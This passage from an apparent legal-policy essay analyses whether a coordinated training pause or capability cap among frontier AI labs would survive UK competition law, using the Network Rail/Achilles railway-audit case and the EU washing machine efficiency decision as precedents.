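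The labs' simplest claim is that they would have paused anyway. Anthropic's own delay shows that a lab sometimes does. If one of the four would have stopped for six weeks without the agreement, the agreement caused only the other 20 weeks of its pause. But the labs' whole case for coordinating is that competition keeps each of them from slowing down alone, so they cannot easily also claim that the agreement changed nothing. The CMA would cite *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to the tribunal, in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

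The labs might do better by arguing that a government would have stepped in. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. If a similar intervention would have happened again, the agreement did not cause those twenty days of delay. But twenty days is only about 11% of a six-month pause, and taking a model off sale does not stop a lab from training the next one. To show that the agreement caused none of the delay, the labs would need evidence that a regulator was about to impose a pause of about the same length on all four of them. The CMA would then ask why they did not wait for the order.

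An accident is the hardest possibility to assess. Suppose that without the pause there was a 4% chance of an accident within six months that would lead governments to shut down frontier AI for two years. The expected loss to customers is 4% of 24 months, or about one month, which is much less than the six months they are certain to lose under the pause. On these figures, the chance would have to be 25% for the pause to save as many months of progress as it takes away. The pause would also have to prevent the accident, not just delay it until after the pause ends.

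This is a crude way to think about a catastrophe, because it counts only delayed products and gives no weight to people's lives. The same omission makes it a fair picture of the effects test, which compares two states of competition.

Events during the pause could change the analysis. The CMA assesses an agreement on the facts as they stand at any given time, except where its effects are irreversible, such as when a company abandons a research project it can never revive. Labs can restart training, so a court would probably also consider later events. If an outsider overtook the labs in the third month, or a serious accident at another company stopped the whole industry in the fourth, the pause might restrict competition less from then on.

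### Whether safety counts as product quality

Companies compete partly on quality, and the CMA's guidance refers to quality "in its various aspects". For some buyers, safety is plainly one of those aspects. A hospital wants a model that does not invent drug doses, and a company that lets an agent use its email wants one that will not send messages without being asked. The labs could therefore argue that a pause improves competition, because they will compete harder on safety once they stop competing on size.

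Some labs say they want to compete on safety. Amodei said Anthropic has long aimed to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top. He also worries about a race to the bottom, in which commercial pressure makes the risks worse. If the labs could show that each had been cutting its testing time to keep up with the others, they could argue that competition had been lowering quality and that a pause would raise it.

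If a lab tested each new model for 60 days in 2024 but only 20 in 2026, and customers reported more serious failures as a result, that would be more useful evidence than a general statement about racing. The labs would still have to show that the pause reversed the trend, because they might spend the six months preparing a very large training run to start as soon as it ended, rather than working on security.

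Even with good evidence, an improvement in safety would not cancel a loss of capability at this stage, because appreciable harm to just one of the things that companies compete over is enough. The labs would have to raise the safety improvement under section 9 unless they could persuade the court that customers do not really experience the missing capability as a loss, perhaps because a model that nobody can trust with long tasks is not much use to them anyway.

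A pause could also make AI safer without increasing competition over safety. If four restaurants agree to close their kitchens for a week to clean them, the food may well be safer afterwards, but the restaurants have not competed over hygiene. They would do that by publishing inspection results and trying to get the best one. A lab has less reason to outdo its rivals during a pause if they have all agreed not to use larger models to win customers.

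Customers can reward developers only for safety they can observe. A buyer can notice when a model leaks data or breaks software, but would find it much harder to notice that one model is slightly less likely than another to help someone make a pathogen.

### A cap that binds only some labs

The effects of a capability cap depend heavily on which labs have models above it. In the earlier example, a cap at 70 at first restricts only one of the four labs, the one that has just finished a model scoring 80.

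The counterfactual is unusually clear because the better model exists and its owner could sell it, so the CMA would not need to predict the result of a training run. It could estimate how much customers would have paid for the model, perhaps from the lab's own launch plans.

Suppose a fifth lab has not signed the agreement. Its best model scores 62, and it gains two points a month, so it reaches 70 after four months and 80 after nine. Customers therefore wait nine months for a model scoring 80, which they could have had immediately without the agreement. From the fifth month, the lab is also the only company selling a model above the cap, where it would otherwise have faced at least one stronger rival. It might charge much more as a result, and the CMA would then have evidence of a price increase, which it lacks in the case of the pause.

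The effect would be smaller if only two of the four labs signed, because customers could turn to the other two, which would be free to sell models that scored 80 or more. The CMA might then struggle to show appreciable harm. The cap would also do almost nothing for safety, except perhaps by setting an example to others.

Competition below the mark could increase or decrease. Several models that all score exactly 70 are easy to substitute for one another, so the labs might cut prices to win customers. But similarity can also make it easier for companies to coordinate, especially when they already meet to discuss one agreement, so the CMA would watch for signs of coordination.

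A cap with no end date would become harder to assess each year. In the first year, there would be a finished model that nobody could buy. By the third, a court would have to guess what the labs would have built after two years of research that the cap had given them little reason to fund. The cap could also move in and out of the prohibition as the market changed, which the CMA accepts can happen to any agreement. It might restrict competition while the signatories led the industry, stop when several outsiders passed them, and start again if those outsiders fell behind or signed up.

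## Railway safety checks and washing machines: proving that a benefit needs the restriction

A pause that restricts competition is still exempt if the labs prove that it meets the four conditions in section 9. Network Rail tried this in 2019 with a rule meant to keep railway workers and passengers safe, and failed. Europe's washing machine makers succeeded in 2000 with an agreement to stop making inefficient machines. Both had a real public benefit to point to, but only the washing machine makers showed that the benefit depended on the restriction.

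### One safety scheme for the railway

Network Rail, a public sector company, owns most of Britain's main railway lines. Contractors who want to send people or machinery onto its tracks must pass an audit of their management systems. In *Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited* (2019), the Competition Appeal Tribunal considered a rule that only one scheme, RISQS, could provide these audits. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, a not-for-profit industry body, runs RISQS.

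Achilles, which checks suppliers in several industries, had run RISQS and its predecessor since 1997. Two other companies took over RISQS in May 2018, and Achilles wanted to set up a rival scheme. It accepted that Network Rail could require RISQS for its own direct contractors, but objected to Network Rail imposing the same requirement on everyone else who needed access to the tracks, such as train companies hiring their own contractors.

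Network Rail replied that it was acting as a safety regulator, so the prohibition did not apply. The CAT disagreed, because giving access to the tracks is part of running a railway, which is an economic activity. It also held that suppliers who signed up to the rules had made an agreement, even though they had no say in the terms.

The CAT rejected Achilles' argument that the rule was a restriction by object. The rule was part of schemes whose purpose was safety, and Network Rail seemed to have wanted a single auditor mainly to avoid duplicate audits. It was also unclear how much harm the rule did. Contractors prefer a scheme that many customers accept, and customers prefer one that covers many contractors, so everyone might have stayed with RISQS even without the rule. The CAT repeated an earlier warning that the object category should not be used to avoid a difficult investigation of effects.

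The labs would cite this part of the judgment, in which a safety purpose helped keep a rule from being classed as a restriction of competition by object. But Network Rail was setting terms for its suppliers and made no commercial gain from the rule. The labs would be agreeing with their closest rivals to hold back their own products, which could harm customers in a much more obvious way.

Achilles did prove a restriction by effect. The CAT found that without the rule, Achilles would have competed with RISQS at least for a time, bringing somewhat lower prices and more variety. The part of the market open to competition was worth perhaps £1.8 million a year, and the CAT saw little scope for price cuts, but the effect only had to be more than insignificant. Network Rail had predicted that customers would stay with RISQS regardless, but the CAT replied that it was "fundamentally not for Network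 Rail" to make that choice for them.

### Why the safety defence failed

Nobody disputed that the audits mattered. In the Tebay accident of 2004, a trailer without working brakes ran away down a hill and killed four railway workers. Achilles's scheme at the time had audited the company operating the trailer but not the trailer itself, and an inquiry was concerned that this had been unclear.

Network Rail said a single scheme had eight safety benefits, including consistent standards, less confusion and faster sharing of warnings. Its head of passenger and public safety feared contractors would choose the most lenient auditor, causing a "race to the bottom". Its expert, Anson Jack, argued that every solution to the problems of having several schemes would add complexity and therefore risk. Achilles' expert, Tony Cox, thought the risk would rise only if Network Rail supervised the schemes badly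 or with too few resources.

The CAT agreed with Cox. Network Rail had to show that its safety aims would be *impossible* to achieve without the rule, and its evidence had several weaknesses:

- Some of its witnesses had imagined 15 or 20 competing schemes, when the only likely newcomer was Achilles.
- Network Rail could set standards for any new scheme, monitor it, and make it link its computer systems to RISQS at its own expense.
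- The construction industry and Norway's oil and gas industry already used several schemes, and Jack agreed that this could be made to work.
- When Achilles first tried to compete, a senior Network Rail safety manager had defended the rule as efficient without mentioning safety.
- The head of passenger and public safety did not know how Network Rail actually used RISQS.

The CAT accepted that the witnesses were sincere and said it did not disagree with them lightly. But general statements about complexity did not help it much. It said that what mattered were "the specific, practical consequences" of allowing another scheme.

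The section 9 defence failed for much the same reason. Network Rail had to prove that the benefits came from the restriction itself, using facts and data, not just economic theory. The CAT thought that good auditing, rather than the ban on other auditors, had made the railway safer. Network Rail also claimed that recognising one more scheme would cost it at least £429,000 a year. The CAT estimated the cost at one extra employee, or £65,000 to £85,000, plus minor technology costs, and thought that competition would probably be worth more than that.

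Network Rail appealed on six grounds but did not challenge the findings on safety (*Network Rail Infrastructure Limited v Achilles Information Limited*, 2020). It argued that the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT) had been wrong to require a causal link between the benefits and the restriction. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in March 2020 (Competition Appeal Tribunal, 2021). The CAT later ordered Network Rail to pay Achilles about £3.9 million in damages, more than twice the annual value of the business in dispute (Competition Appeal Tribunal, 2022).

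The labs' position is better than Network Rail's in one respect, because a pause is itself the safety measure, whereas Network Rail added a restriction to its safety measure, the audits. But the CAT would still compare the pause with what careful labs would otherwise do, not with a world in which nobody tests anything. Evidence that AI is dangerous, like the evidence about Tebay, would show why safety matters but not that this particular restriction is needed.

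Suppose the labs say they need six months to secure their model weights. The CAT would want to know what the work involves, how long each part takes, and why the labs cannot do it while training continues. If four months' work could be done during training, the labs would have a case for a two-month pause at most. They would also need documents from before the agreement that give safety as the reason for the pause.

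### The washing machines

In the 1990s, EU energy labels graded washing machines from A, the most efficient, to G. Members of CECED, the European association of appliance makers, agreed in 1997 to stop making or importing machines in classes E, F and G after the end of that year, and most of those in class D after 1999. The companies that first signed had about 90% of the market, and later signatories raised this to 95%. The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), the official Spanish text of its decision, puts the number of models to be withdrawn at 1,718 out of 2,730. These were 63% of the models but only 10–11% of the machines sold in 1997. (The date in the title appears to be a misprint for January 2000, the date given by EESC (2004).)

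The Commission found that the agreement was a restriction by object. Customers compared machines partly on energy use, and the agreement would stop them from choosing less efficient ones, which were usually cheaper. Makers that already concentrated on efficient machines could be certain that their competitors would stop selling less efficient ones. This certainty was valuable in a market that had stopped growing.

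Safety floors are usually easier to defend than performance ceilings, but the finding shows that a regulator can object to a floor too. The washing machine makers had agreed only on a floor, which any of them could exceed, but their agreement removed products that people were buying. The CMA could make the same objection if labs agreed to withdraw every existing model that failed a new safety standard.

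The washing machine makers had also set themselves a collective target for average efficiency, which the Commission did not treat as a restriction because no company had a quota. In the same year it cleared a similar target set by electric motor makers with 80% of EU sales, who planned to halve their sales of inefficient motors by 2003 (Agence Europe's *Voluntary agreement between European manufacturers of electric motors to reduce sales* (2000)). Labs could probably adopt a shared goal of halving serious security incidents if each decided for itself how to contribute.

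The Commission also found that several makers had begun to phase out inefficient machines in 1996, while still negotiating, because they already felt bound by the spirit of the agreement. It treated this as an agreement or at least a concerted practice. Labs that slow down while still discussing a pause could likewise be treated as parties to an agreement or concerted practice.

The Commission then exempted the agreement until it expired at the end of 2001. It expected the annual electricity use of Europe's washing machines, which was 38 terawatt-hours in 1995, to fall by 7.5 terawatt-hours by 2015. A more efficient machine would cost €6 to €60 more to make, but its owner would recover the extra cost through lower bills within 9 to 40 months, and machines lasted 12 years on average.

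The Commission also put a price on the pollution that power stations would avoid. CECED's estimates for 2010, and the Commission's values for each tonne, give roughly these totals:

| Pollutant | Reduction (tonnes) | Value per tonne | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3.5 million | €41–61 | €144–214 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 | €4,000–7,000 | €68–119 million |
| Nitrogen oxides | 6,000 | €3,000–5,000 | €18–30 million |

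The Commission concluded that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra cost of buying the machines.

A UK court would probably still have regard to the European Commission's decision *2000/475/EC* (2000). The UK's statute website marks it as revoked, but that presumably concerns its status as legislation inherited from the EU. The Commission does not appear to have withdrawn it.

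### Whether avoiding a catastrophe is progress

The Commission took a broad view of technical and economic progress in the washing machine case, reasoning that machines doing the same job with less pollution were economically more efficient. AI that does the same job with less risk of disaster could be progress in the same sense, so a pause on training might meet the first condition even though it does not look much like progress. The CAT left room for this argument too, since it considered what it would have had to decide if Network Rail's rule *had* made the railway safer.

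The pause must also cause the improvement. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster whenever the labs build it. If they stop for six months and do nothing useful, they postpone the danger, but the chance is still 1% when they resume. If they use the time to reduce the chance to 0.8%, they can claim a benefit, provided they could not have done the same work without stopping.

The CMA associates such benefits mainly with agreements that combine complementary skills, as when one company's research helps another finish a product. An agreement that only stops training doesn't combine any skills. The labs would save the cost of the cancelled training runs, but the CMA thinks savings in fixed costs are less likely to reach customers. The labs would have a stronger case if they pooled their safety research during the pause, but they could count the benefits of that research only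 if it depended on the pause.

### Whether the public counts as consumers

Consumers must also receive a fair share of the benefits, which normally means that the benefits at least compensate the users of the products concerned. In its 2023 green agreements guidance, the CMA made an exception for agreements to fight climate change. It will exempt them if they meet this condition when it counts "the totality of the climate change benefits to all UK consumers" (quoted in Sidley's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Publishes Green Agreements Guidance*, 2023).

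Suppose an agreement costs a product's users £50 million, saves them £20 million, and spares other people in the UK £60 million of climate damage. It fails under the general rule because the users are £30 million worse off. Under the climate rule, the benefits total £80 million, so the agreement can pass.

There appears to be no such rule for AI safety, so a pause with the same figures would fail if the £60 million came from a lower risk of an AI disaster.

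The labs could ask the CMA to extend its climate exception to AI. The CMA justified that exception by the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change", according to Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes final Green Agreements Guidance*, and a catastrophe caused by AI would be exceptional too. But the CMA also expected cooperation between companies to help the UK meet its binding net zero commitments, as Freeths' *Green Agreements* (2023) explains, and the UK has no equivalent target for AI risk. Before the CMA settled the guidance, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb urged it to apply the climate approach more widely and to count benefits worldwide, but the CMA did neither.

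The limit to UK benefits may matter less than it seems. People in the UK would receive only a small part of the benefit of preventing a global disaster, but that part has to outweigh only the pause's harm to competition in the UK.

In court, the labs might do better with the washing machine decision. The Commission thought the environmental benefits to society would give users a fair share even if buyers gained nothing individually. If a UK court accepted this reasoning, the labs could count the benefits to the public without any special rule for AI. However, washing machine buyers did gain individually, so the exemption did not depend on that reasoning. The Commission has since taken a narrower approach than the CMA takes to climate agreements, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA publishes its sustainability guidance*.

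A simpler argument is that almost everyone in Britain is now a user. The CMA's definition of consumers includes indirect users, and someone whose bank or hospital uses a lab's models may well be one. If 95% of the public use AI directly or indirectly, a benefit to the public is nearly the same as a benefit to users, and the general rule might be enough. A claimant would reply that a bank customer who barely benefits from AI is a very different consumer from a software company waiting for the next model, but it is hard to see why the law should ignore the bank customer's safety.

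### Whether shared testing would be enough

Ashurst's *New UK Green Agreements Guidance published* explains that when the CMA considers whether a green agreement's restriction is indispensable, it counts a less restrictive alternative against the restriction only if the alternative would be as effective. The Commission rejected all three alternatives it considered to the ban on inefficient washing machines, for reasons that apply fairly well to AI.

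| Alternative for washing machines | Why it was not enough | Similar measure for AI | Does the reason apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collective target | Powerful retailers could go on ordering inefficient machines | A shared goal for reducing incidents | Partly, because large customers may still demand the most capable model |
| Information campaigns | Buyers ignored the cost of pollution to others | Publishing safety test results | Largely, because outsiders bear much of the risk |
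| An eco-label | It rewarded the best machines but left the worst on sale | A safety certificate | Yes, if uncertified models stay on sale |

Compulsory shared testing, with no release until independent evaluators have passed a model, is an alternative the labs would find harder to rule out. They would have to show what danger remains after such testing.

The labs' best answer is that some dangers arise before release. Someone might steal the model, or it might cause damage while the lab is using it internally. A test just before release comes too late to prevent either. But the labs could test models at intervals during training, or require better security before a large run begins. They could also agree to wait before using a new model for AI research. They would need to give a specific reason why each of these measures would fail.

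Evidence from past failures might show whether a pause is necessary. Suppose outside experts review 20 serious incidents and conclude that better testing would have caught 15 of them. The labs should then agree on better testing, and explain how a pause would have prevented the other five. If those five all happened during training runs that were too fast for anyone to supervise properly, a slower training schedule might be enough without a pause.

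The plain six-month pause would probably fail this condition, because it stops every lab for the same period regardless of what its models can do. A pause triggered by a failed test would be easier to defend, but the labs would still have to explain why one company's failure should stop the others. They might argue that their models are built in much the same way and that nobody yet knows the cause of the failure.

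### What competition would remain

The pause has a good chance of meeting the last condition, which concerns how much competition remains. The washing machine makers held 95% of their market, but they still competed on price, brand and technical features. About 90% of the machines sold were unaffected by the agreement, and anyone outside it could keep selling the rest.

The labs would likewise compete on price, speed and features during a pause, and developers outside the agreement could train whatever they liked. According to LexBlog, the green guidance does not treat eliminating competition for a limited period as an obstacle to exemption. If the CMA took the same view of AI, the six-month limit would help the labs on this point more than on others, but a capability cap with no end date would not benefit.

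In Network Rail's case, the CAT looked at the part of the market made up of people who needed access to the tracks, rather than the whole market for auditing railway suppliers, and would have found that the rule could eliminate competition there. A claimant could similarly point to customers who need the most capable models for very long tasks. If only the four labs can serve those customers, a pause might end competition to improve that service, even if there is still plenty of competition for simpler work.

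### A small change in a small risk

The labs must prove all of this on the balance of probabilities. They could meet that standard even though the catastrophe will probably never happen, because they must prove that the pause reduces the risk, not that the catastrophe would have happened without it. Similarly, a car maker can prove that seat belts save lives, even though any particular driver will probably not have a serious crash. The labs must also prove that the pause reduces the risk by enough to compensate consumers for what they lose.

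The benefit of seat belts is easier to estimate because there have been millions of crashes to study. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, and small differences between estimates can decide the result. Suppose a catastrophe would cost people in the UK £1 trillion, and a pause would cost UK subscribers £90 million. The expected benefit to people in the UK would exceed the cost to subscribers only if the pause reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.009 percentage points.

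| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Compared with a cost of £90 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £1 billion | 11 times as much |
| 1 in 10,000 | £100 million | Slightly more |
| 1 in 100,000 | £10 million | About a ninth |

To break even, the pause needs to reduce the chance by about one in 11,000. Reasonable experts could disagree about the true reduction by a factor of 100, and a judge would have no obvious way to choose between them.

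The washing machine makers did not have this problem, because the Commission could follow each step from a machine's electricity use to the pollution it caused and the cost of that pollution. The estimates also did not have to be exact, because the estimated benefits were more than seven times the costs. The agreement would still have been worthwhile if the real benefits had been only a third of the estimate.

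The makers' evidence also faced less scrutiny. They had notified their agreement under the old system, and the Commission relied on many figures from their own trade association. Network Rail had to defend its evidence at a trial, where a competitor's barrister cross-examined its witnesses. Labs can no longer notify an agreement in advance, so their witnesses would probably face cross-examination too.

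A tribunal should also be wary of arguments that depend mainly on the size of the disaster. If the labs said a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion, the pause would break even if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by about one in 110,000. A company that assumed a large enough loss could justify almost any restriction with almost no evidence that it works. The tribunal would probably want good evidence about the probability, however large the possible loss.

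A pause could also increase the risk, perhaps because less careful developers catch up or because the labs all start huge training runs on the day it ends. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the pause lowers the risk by one in 10,000 and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by two in 10,000. The pause will probably help, but on average it increases the risk by 0.2 in 10,000. It is therefore not enough to show that a pause is more likely than not to make AI safer.

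The labs could start with smaller failures that they can measure, and compare a lab that pauses training with one that does the same safety work while continuing to train. Network Rail failed to make this kind of comparison. Suppose evaluators give a model 10,000 difficult tasks and count 12 dangerous failures, then count four after a six-month pause spent on safety work. If another lab does the same work without pausing and reduces its failures from 12 to five, the work prevented most of the failures, and the pause prevented perhaps one more.

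Even good evidence of this kind is incomplete, because fewer small failures may not mean a lower chance of catastrophe. An official estimate of that chance would help, just as the Commission's figures for the cost of pollution helped the washing machine makers. Achilles cited *Hilti* (1991), an EU case, to argue that setting and enforcing safety standards is mainly a job for public authorities. A tribunal would probably trust a public body's assessment more than one from experts hired by the labs. But if the government had concluded that a pause was necessary, the tribunal might ask why it had not ordered one.
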